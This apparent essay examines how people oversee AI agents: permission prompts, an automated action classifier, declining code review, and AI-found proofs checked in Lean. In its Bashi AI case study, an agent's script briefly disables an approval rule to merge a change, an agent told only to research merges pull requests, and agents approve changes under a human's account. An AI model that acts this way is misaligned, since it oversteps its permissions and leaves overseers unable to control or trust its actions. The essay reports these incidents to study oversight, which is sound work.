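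Plans also address the most common reasons developers intervene. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they had stepped in, 65 percent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 54 percent said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers know what they want better than the agent does, and a plan lets them use that knowledge.

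Plans are probably easier to dispute because people can understand them, which also makes them a better place for human judgment. The 39 percent figure does not show whether people notice the dangerous parts of a plan or only the parts they dislike. To find out, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic did with single commands.

A good plan doesn't guarantee good work, either. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues assumed that the agent followed its plan. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." But a practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues asked an agent to change one project, gave it access to a whole workspace, and found that it had changed other projects too. Developers who approve only the plan still need a way to check the agent's steps.

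### From human approval to a classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, low-risk actions such as reading files go ahead without a check. For other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to allow something it shouldn't. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the two passes together blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

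On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22 it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans a week later. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Manual approval remained the default for non-interactive runs, agents built with Anthropic's developer kit and a special configuration for health data.

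Many users had already stopped approving every action manually. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some time either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Auto mode's classifier gives these people a check they did not have, but Anthropic had earlier conceded that the mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

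Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model judged how serious the harm was.

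One advantage of auto mode is that no human approves each action, so people who rely on sign-offs cannot mistake an approval for evidence that someone examined the action.

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use. This advice is sensible, but users have to recognize that a change is high-stakes and then read commands they have had little recent practice reading. Bainbridge described a similar problem among industrial operators who had to take over only in an emergency. High stakes also don't reliably make people careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did.

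### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to do their own work while judging plans, actions and explanations that arrive faster than they can follow. Because most approval requests are routine, users answer them out of habit and cannot easily switch to careful thought when an unusual one appears. The agent also takes over the tasks that used to keep users' skills and critical thinking in practice.

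Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make users even more careless. The researchers present this as a risk and do not show that it happens. If it did happen, users would reject fewer plans, and the agents would appear to be improving.

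The evidence for the argument is uneven. Attention plausibly fades over a long series of prompts, and Anthropic's experiment supports this, but a night's sleep might restore it. The paper's evidence of lasting damage comes from research on other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and on older kinds of automation, not from tracking developers over time. Delegating the coding may also harm skill more than overseeing the agent does, since a developer who delegated all of it and checked nothing would get even less practice.

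The paper proposes six groups of remedies, some for the companies that build agents and some for the employers that use them:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Behavioral monitoring | Employers plant known errors and count how many users catch |
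| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the work without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | People take breaks and share long tasks in shifts |
| Role design | The person who reviews does not benefit from approving |

By planting errors, an employer could run its own version of Anthropic's experiment with its own staff and code. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use it to measure performance. They recommend combining several remedies but do not test any combination. They also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

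Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize as they happen. The second is that better explanations and logs would help. They agree, but doubt that worn-out users would study them. The survey by Salerno and colleagues supports this doubt, since 42 percent of respondents sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The third is that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated the necessary progress, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on the approvals of inattentive people is a poor way to achieve alignment.

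None of these replies addresses auto mode, in which the agent may be no better aligned but another machine oversees it. The paper accepts automated checks for matters that require no judgment. But deciding whether a command is dangerous seems to require judgment, and the classifier did it far better than the testers.

People have a clearer advantage when the danger of an action depends on what they meant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code, and it tried to delete the copies on the shared server as well. The user could have quickly said whether they wanted that. An agent can ask, and Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking makes good use of what the user knows, but the agent still decides which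 questions to ask, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

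## Engineers who review and answer for code written by agents

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code that other developers may review before the change becomes part of the product. An engineer reviewing one sees the agent's finished work rather than the single action shown in a permission prompt. Even after letting an agent run unwatched for an hour, the engineer can still read the code, test it and send it back. Careful review of pull requests could therefore give engineers real control even if they approve nearly every permission prompt.

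### What a careful reviewer checks

Developers on a project keep an agreed version of the code, called the main branch. To change it, a developer or an agent edits a separate copy and opens a pull request. The reviewer sees a description, the results of automatic tests and the diff, which lists every line the change adds or removes. The reviewer can approve the change or ask for a different one. After approval, someone merges the change into the main branch, and the company later packages the merged changes into a release for its customers.

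Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $100 or more, and an agent writes this rule:

*if total > 100, then delivery = 0*

The agent also writes two tests, one for a $50 order and one for a $150 order, and the code passes both. The line looks right at a glance, but a customer who spends exactly $100 has to pay for delivery. A reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the code with the shop's offer or by trying an order of $100. The reviewer should also ask about things the diff doesn't show, such as whether the total includes tax and whether another part of the program also calculates delivery. To think of these questions, an engineer has to know the shop as well as the code.

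### Deciding, executing and delivering

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that engineers will remain in charge because of work such as reviewing and answering for code. They divide software development into three layers: deciding what to build, designing and writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for it. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer. The other two remain because somebody has to weigh what users need against what the business wants and be accountable for the product. Both jobs require a deep understanding of the code and the business, which takes time to acquire.

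Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator. They expect agents to do most of the hard cognitive work and engineers to mostly supervise them and keep them under control. Narayanan repeated the comparison in a conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), and suggested that the outer layers may even be expanding.

They expect better models to make little difference to this. Once every company can delegate a decision to AI, making that decision well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. They also think even instant, perfect coding would change little, because coding was never most of the job. They cite a 2019 paper which found that developers spent 9 to 61 percent of their time coding, depending on the study.

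They looked into layoffs at Block, Snap and Intuit that executives or the press had linked to AI, and found other causes, such as earlier overhiring and investor pressure. They also cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. As with radiologists, this evidence shows that companies still want the workers, but it doesn't show whether the workers control the machines.

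The developer Simon Willison reports being mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. from supervising agents, and Narayanan and Kapoor have had similar experiences. This supports their claim that supervision is real work, but it also raises a concern, because exhausted engineers may review the afternoon's pull requests less carefully.

### More code, few more releases

Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking figures are that agents led developers to write eight times as many lines of code but publish only 30 percent more releases. The figures come from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, who studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Then they compared how the two developers' output changed over the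 next 30 weeks. The table shows output after adoption as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been:

| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All AI tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Narayanan and Kapoor paired an eightfold increase in code with a 30 percent increase in releases, but the two figures come from different columns. The eightfold increase is for agents that work alongside a developer, which raised releases by only 20 percent. The 30 percent increase is for all the tools together, and goes with 17 times as much code. The corrected figures make the contrast between code and releases stronger.

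Demirer and colleagues conclude that human work at the later stages holds back output. Careful review could be part of the reason, but a queue also forms when reviewers have too many pull requests and skim them all. Agents tend to write longer code for the same job, and developers may never have meant to release some of it. The study doesn't measure quality directly, but it does show that new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, while total use of each month's new apps did not increase.

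Demirer and colleagues are also less sure than Narayanan and Kapoor that the bottleneck will last. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, but newer agents open pull requests themselves. As agents take over later stages of development, the gap between code and releases may narrow.

Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. They report that only 44 percent of the agents' code survived into what developers saved, and that "vibe-coded" changes introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of human-only changes. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) have since revised these figures to 59 percent and 3.8 times in *SWE-chat*, using more than three times as many sessions. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when an agent had written practically all the code, 0.15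 when a person and an agent had both contributed, and 0.12 when a person had written everything.

The developers in these sessions corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. This is good evidence that they were actively involved, but the vulnerability figures do not measure what their supervision achieved. Narayanan and Kapoor use "vibe coding" for work that nobody supervises or reviews, while Baumann and colleagues count any session in which the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the saved lines. An engineer who read every line but typed none would therefore count as a vibe coder in the dataset. Developers objected about as often in vibe-coded sessions as in others.

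Developers also kept more of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything (65 percent) than in mixed sessions (56 percent). Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the code was better or because the developers were less critical. The share of sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over 50 percent in recent months. The developers all chose to publish their logs, though, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool, so other developers may behave differently.

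### When reviewers have twice as much to read

Engineers could spend more time than ever on review and still examine each change less closely. This seems to have happened at a software company described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

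The company roughly met its target in the tenth month. Its total number of pull requests was 3.1 times the early 2025 level, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent, while people still approved about half without commenting. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

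Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of how the total amount of review changed:

*with a human comment: 3.1 × 21 / 39 ≈ 1.7 times as many*

*without one: 3.1 × 79 / 61 ≈ 4 times as many*

So people commented on more pull requests than before, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but the number with no human comment grew much faster. Someone who measured only the hours engineers spent reviewing could easily have concluded that human control was getting stronger.

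Approval without a comment doesn't prove carelessness, since a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to say. The share of changes that developers later withdrew also stayed flat, and so did fixes after merging. Perhaps the human reviews that disappeared had added little, or the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught. But withdrawals and fixes reflect only the mistakes that somebody has noticed, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

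The company had good reason to let code review decline, because its target was based on the number of merged pull requests and slow reviewers lowered that number. But He and colleagues had no similar company without AI to compare it with, so agents may not have caused the decline.

Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they began working with agents, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. Agent use was associated with 77 percent longer pull request descriptions and modest improvements in testing, and Awan found no sign that developers were putting in less effort.

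This is the best evidence against blaming agents for superficial review, but it has two weaknesses. Agents may have written many of the longer descriptions and extra tests, which would then be little evidence about the developers. Developers in the comparison group could also have used AI without leaving a trace, since people often save an agent's work under their own names, as Demirer and colleagues point out. That would understate the difference between developers who use AI and those who don't. For a customer who relies on code review, though, the cause matters less than the result. If reviewers everywhere are examining code less, their approvals are weaker evidence than they used to be, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

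### Do engineers understand the code they approve?

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders for the LeadDev AI Code Review Report, 82 percent said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). But only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In answer to another question, 58 percent said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

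Reviewers also lacked information about the wider system. Only 18 percent of respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the overall design and how much damage it could do. Sixty-eight percent said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed a closer look. Of the four conditions of control, these reviewers had the power to refuse a change but often lacked the knowledge to decide whether they should.

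The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if managers believe that human reviewers can't keep up. The answers are also opinions about understanding, which people often judge badly, so experiments provide a better test.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website for a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only general advice, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students who had used the agent did substantially worse when they answered questions about their own websites afterward. Among the agent's users, novices' code worked as well as experts' code, but the novices understood theirs less well. A manager who looked only at the finished websites could not have told which students would be able to spot a problem later.

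Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether 35 students, academics and professional developers could find errors planted in short programs. Each participant wrote one program alone and another with an AI chatbot, and saw only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three, for example by changing a plus to a minus or shifting a number by one. They had not mentioned the test beforehand, so that nobody would study the code more than usual.

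On average, participants found 11 percent more errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished the search 20 percent faster. The difference was modest, but participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. The programs were short and the chatbot ran on a much weaker model than current agents use, so the result may not apply to large projects. It still suggests that engineers can use AI without losing their understanding of the code if they stay involved in the work.

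Experienced developers can also get good results without understanding the solution, or understand it and get poor results. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. One developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer could not explain the solution. Another explained the solution well, but the code passed only 31 tests. For the other eight, performance and understanding matched.

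These experiments tested the people who produced the code, not colleagues who reviewed it. Reviewers have always had to approve code they did not write, but they could ask the author why a line was there. If the author had an agent write the code and never understood it, the reviewer can ask only the agent.

### Seventy-one approvals at Bashi AI

Even a company that requires a second person's approval may not know whether a second person was involved. Bashi AI is a London startup whose software analyzes borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. In September 2026 it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its clients' data. It planned to show the auditors that someone other than the author had approved each change. Its technical lead, Adam Manji, then checked what those approvals consisted of (Manji 2026, *Who Approved This?*).

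The company had three engineers, including Manji, and many agents. Agents had no GitHub accounts of their own and worked through the engineers' accounts. From October 3, GitHub let nobody merge a change into the main branch unless an account other than the author's had approved it and the required tests had passed. A change by one of Manji's colleagues typically went through these steps:

1. The colleague, usually with an agent's help, wrote the change and opened a pull request from the colleague's own account.
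2. One of Manji's agents reviewed it and checked that the exact version awaiting approval had passed its tests.
3. The same agent submitted an approval through Manji's account.
4. Another of Manji's agents merged the change.

GitHub then showed one engineer's work with another engineer's approval, as the rule required. Over the next two weeks, all 263 changes merged into the main branch, leaving aside routine updates by a bot, satisfied the rule:

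| Approval came from | Pull request came from | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's account | Manji's account, through an agent | 185 |
| A colleague's account | The other colleague's account | 7 |
| Manji's account, through an agent | A colleague's account, marked as agent-assisted | 57 |
| Manji's account, through an agent | A colleague's account, unmarked | 14 |
| Total | | 263 |

The last two groups total 71 merges, or 27 percent, whose only approval was one an agent had filed under Manji's name. In 57 of them, agents had also helped write the change.

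GitHub records which account approved a change, which version it approved and when, but not who was using the account. Manji could partly fill this gap with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, which show that an agent submitted every approval Manji's account gave to a colleague's work during this period. But the transcripts don't show who made the decision. Sometimes Manji made it and told an agent to submit the approval, and at other times Manji left it to an agent with instructions to review the change critically. GitHub would have the same entry for a pull request Manji studied for an hour and one Manji never opened, and Manji kept no separate note of which was which.

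Some of the 71 approved changes may therefore have been examined, but neither an auditor nor Manji can now find out how many. By mid-October, 43 of the changes had reached the live product.

The other 192 approvals came from the two colleagues' accounts, and Manji had no transcripts from their machines. One colleague described having agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checking their findings and deciding what to post. This engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". That is more than just signing off, but someone who checks only what an agent found may miss problems it overlooked.

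Both colleagues said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or a boundary value like the $100 order. One ran an agent's test five times, and it failed three times even though it had passed in the automatic check. The same engineer approved two other pull requests on the condition that a wrong figure was fixed. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it treated both as ordinary approvals, and they went into the product through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer had the knowledge, visibility and time to catch the error, but lost the power to block the changes by approving them.

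Agents could also use Manji's account to change the rules. On September 29, before the stricter period began, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests. Manji's team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents in September and October, but 35 of them were instructions that nothing enforced.

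The evidence comes from a few weeks at one very small company, and Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and used Claude to help analyze the data and draft the paper. But Manji had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in the company's own controls just before an audit. Other companies could also easily get into the habit of letting agents use people's accounts.

Manji recommends giving agents separate accounts and counting approvals only from a list of people whose accounts no agent can use. This would be a clear improvement because it would show who approved a code change, though not whether that person had read it. Bashi AI had not adopted these measures three days after the study ended, but Manji planned to do so before the audit.

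### Can accountability keep review honest?

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate the objection that companies won't pay for careful supervision. They reply that society can choose to keep people accountable through shared norms, law and policy, even if AI becomes able to work without people. They think liability law and industry-specific rules already do much of this. They argue that when a poorly supervised agent deletes a company's database, the story spreads because such carelessness is unusual, and serves as a warning to other developers.

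Bashi AI's experience gives this reply some support. Its clients wanted proof that it protected their documents, and the coming audit led Manji to examine approvals that had looked normal. But SOC 2 does not itself require a second person to review each change. Narayanan and Kapoor say that software has very few regulatory barriers, and most software engineers have no professional seal to lose, as structural engineers do.

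Norms for accountability and review are unsettled too. The LeadDev survey asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. About 48 percent of respondents chose the person who requested the change, and only 14 percent chose the person who approved it. If approvers expect someone else to take the blame, they have less reason to read the code carefully. Only 14 percent of respondents said their organizations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

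Viral stories are also a poor guide to how common careless supervision is. A deleted database gets attention at once, but nobody reports that an engineer approved code without reading it unless someone traces a failure back to that approval. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge much of this problem, calling the inability to detect a rise in poorly supervised use of AI for high-stakes tasks "one of the most critical data gaps we have today".

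Companies could narrow that gap by recording which defects get past their reviewers. CodeRabbit says it lets most of its own low-risk changes go out without human review but tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review must submit their work to a human reviewer until their record improves. Few companies seem to collect this data. In the LeadDev survey, 22 percent of respondents said their organizations tracked defects that reached production, and 24 percent said they tracked no measure of code review.

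## Researchers who direct AI in mathematics and AI research

Engineers who review an agent's code usually know what the code should do, because they or their colleagues decided what to build. Researchers who direct AI can know less about what to expect. By late 2026, agents were finding the central ideas of major proofs, so a researcher could receive a result that no person had thought of. How well the researcher can judge such a result depends largely on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but most AI research has no comparable check.

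### An algorithm that nobody requested

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. Computer scientists came to assume that it was impossible, and used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) disproved this assumption in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* with an algorithm whose exponent is 1.9992. For a million numbers, the formula gives only about 1 percent fewer steps, so the result matters more for theory than for practice.

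An Anthropic employee studying open problems in cryptography with an internal model had asked it to verify and improve some designs that are secure only if a certain problem is hard. Claude instead found the algorithm, a faster way to solve that problem. The session produced 16 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, without any human input.

The main idea concerns multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers, to get a third. The usual fast methods compute every entry in the third matrix, but researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM into a question about only some of its entries. Claude adapted a method from 1982 to skip work needed only for the other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with different formulas and failed.

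Anthropic shared the algorithm with the researchers in September 2026. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of Claude's steps with published results, and worked out further consequences. They take full responsibility for the paper. After they finished writing, an Anthropic model checked the main results by computer.

The two computer scientists had real control over what they published, because they knew the subject, could see the whole argument and were free to reject it. The employee had less control over the research itself, because their instructions did not determine what the model ended up doing. Claude's change of direction was still welcome, since there is little point in improving a design that rests on a false assumption.

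AI agents can also help simplify an AI's proof. On October 14, Karingula and Lovett (2026) published *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, which gives an easier argument for a weaker version of the result. They directed the investigation and judged the proposals, while a large group of agents explored alternative strategies.

### Understanding the proof afterward

Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, had a larger part in a result from December 2026. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. For example, if we allow the square root of −5, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians use an object called a class group to measure how badly it fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, in systems built from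 square roots of negative numbers, a certain part of these groups has an average size of exactly 2 for each odd prime. Other mathematicians had proved the case of the prime 3 in 1971, but the next case, 5, remained open until DeepMind's agents proved it.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a system of agents called Cogentic first improved the known upper limit on the average, then proved that the average stays below some fixed number. The research team pushed it to find the exact value, and it eventually did. Only then did Pagano understand the argument well enough to see the idea behind it. He turned it into a general method for any odd prime and gave that back to the agents, who used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to write a second paper.

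Pagano's understanding therefore changed what the agents did next, which is good evidence that he was directing them. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) likewise reports that the system made the discoveries under his guidance. But another DeepMind agent, Aletheia2, contributed to his understanding by breaking down Cogentic's long proofs and helping people extract the general method.

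Cogentic also does much of the reviewing. Several agents try to prove a result in parallel, and other agents review their drafts, treating every step as wrong until it is proved. Some reviewers criticize one draft at a time, while others compare drafts to look for shared mistakes. The coordinating agent is not allowed to guess the answer or favor an approach.

Other results needed much less direction. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, reported that in November 2026 Google released six papers that Cogentic had produced from the original problem statements without a mathematician. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a contrast between 377 results that OpenAI released in October, mostly from single prompts, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that took months of expert guidance. Expert direction still seems to help with some problems,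 but these cases do not show which problems will need it when the models improve.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

All the proofs of 3SUM, Cohen–Lenstra and Riemann were checked in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics in a form a computer can verify. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic assumptions, or axioms. It rejects invalid steps whether they come from a famous mathematician or an AI. People who trust the kernel can accept a theorem without following the argument for it.

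Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow, but Claude did it for Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. A follow-up to the 3SUM paper, *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026), reports that translation into Lean also exposed three errors in a draft, including one about a factor of 2. However, the follow-up's Lean code leaves out the algorithms' running times, which the check of the original 3SUM result included. A reader who knew only that both papers were checked in Lean would miss this difference.

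People also have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. Otherwise they may prove what noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls "a theorem that is true and off target". Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. They write that above any number there are primes p and q that differ by at most 2, but forget to require that p and q be different. This is easy to miss because two different primes above 2 cannot differ by 1, so the statement is otherwise correct. Without that requirement, 13 and 13 count as a pair, and the statement follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. Lean would accept the proof, though it would not show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

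Work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how little a person who directs AI may have to read. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a short note, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

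The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
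| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Only the first question requires a person to judge what the mathematics means. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide to the code, says that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 contain the argument, which computers can check.

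Hardly anyone understood that argument when the proof was confirmed. Experts could not make sense of Alpöge's outline, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that it read as if an insane person had written it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own computer check within a day and began writing an explanation with the help of three AI systems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a 265-page draft that still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses. These are gaps in the explanation, not in the Lean proof.

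A mathematician who endorses this proof without understanding it lacks knowledge and sight, two of the four conditions of control. The endorsement is still excellent evidence that the theorem is true, because the checkers have verified the proof. But a proof can be valid whatever the AI was trying to do, so passing the check is almost no evidence about whether the AI is aligned or how it would handle work that no program can check.

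### Who answers for the proof?

Mathematicians have not settled what a human name on such a proof should mean. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, which states that credit and responsibility belong to people. David Holmes, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine several things, including having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility and being able to answer questions. AI separates these, and companies differ in how they assign authorship. OpenAI now publishes results under its own name, Anthropic has listed Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names people.

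GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced almost all the mathematics in the first version of *Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over sextic fields* (2026), and Claude reviewed it and wrote the draft. The human author then checked the paper line by line, rewrote most of it, and stated that they understood it completely. The author also has AI-generated proofs of several other cases and plans to combine three of them with this one in a larger paper, but only after fully understanding and verifying them.

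This takes time that other authors may not spend, and readers can't tell from a byline alone which authors were careful. Hexagon, a new site for mathematical papers, asks contributors to disclose how much of a paper AI wrote and how much of it they understand. That is more than GitHub asks of someone who approves code. The answers are still self-reported, and Johannes Schmitt, who co-wrote the declaration, says some mathematicians already conceal their use of AI.

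### Can AI choose the experiments?

In the lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan also argued that AI is much better at tasks whose results can be verified, and that creativity is a prime example of a task whose results can't be. He thought that language models were nowhere near making the surprising connections between distant fields that people associate with great discoveries. The Cohen–Lenstra proof weakens this claim about connections. Cogentic used ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave on average over long periods, to show that a large set of errors canceled out. Number theorists had used ergodic theory before, so the connection was not entirely new, but people had been stuck on the problem for decades. The proof is still consistent with Narayanan's point about verification, because proofs are among the most verifiable research results.

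AI research is harder to verify than mathematics. No proof checker can confirm that a new training method makes models more honest, for example, because "honest" has no agreed formal definition and the answer depends on how models behave in situations nobody has tried. Researchers have to run experiments, which require a lot of expensive computing when the models are large. They call the ability to choose good experiments "research taste", and many expected it to remain human for longer than coding.

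*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, reports that Anthropic compared next steps proposed by Claude models with those of human researchers in real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's proposal was judged better than the researcher's in 50 percent of cases, which would make the two about equal. Claude Mythos's was judged better in 60 percent.

This is some evidence that choosing what to try next will not remain a human specialty. But a step that looks better may not work better, and finding out would require trying both. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that people will move on to harder decisions, such as choosing the goal.

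Comparing next steps in a session already under way does not test the choice of question, because somebody has already made it. Somebody also has to decide whether a question is worth the money, whether an experiment is too dangerous to run, and whether the measure of success is the right one. A model that is very efficient at raising an honesty score could waste a lot of computing if the score measures only politeness. The figures do not show whether people or models are better at these decisions.

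Another test of research judgment is less favorable to AI. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had judged one proposal in each pair better, and other researchers agreed with those judgments about 77 percent of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, while guessing would give about 50 percent. Judging a whole proposal may be harder than choosing the next step in a project already under way.

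In the same benchmark, researchers' first opinions of the proposals agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Agreement improved only after the researchers discussed their scores and the designers kept the most confident judgments. A laboratory that had one researcher approve each of an AI's proposals would therefore learn little from any single approval.

### Following research inside a laboratory

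AI companies have reason to let models do more of their own research. To judge how much control the staff keep, outsiders would need to know how much of the research AI does and how much of it people review. Anthropic's figures on research taste don't show either. A company's announcement that an AI had built its own successor wouldn't settle the question either. As Narayanan points out in *What will be left for us to work on?*, it could mean that a model had proposed many small changes and kept the ones that passed an automatic test, or that AI had replaced the creativity of researchers around the world. Researchers would keep a good deal of control in the first case if they had chosen the test, but might have little in the second.

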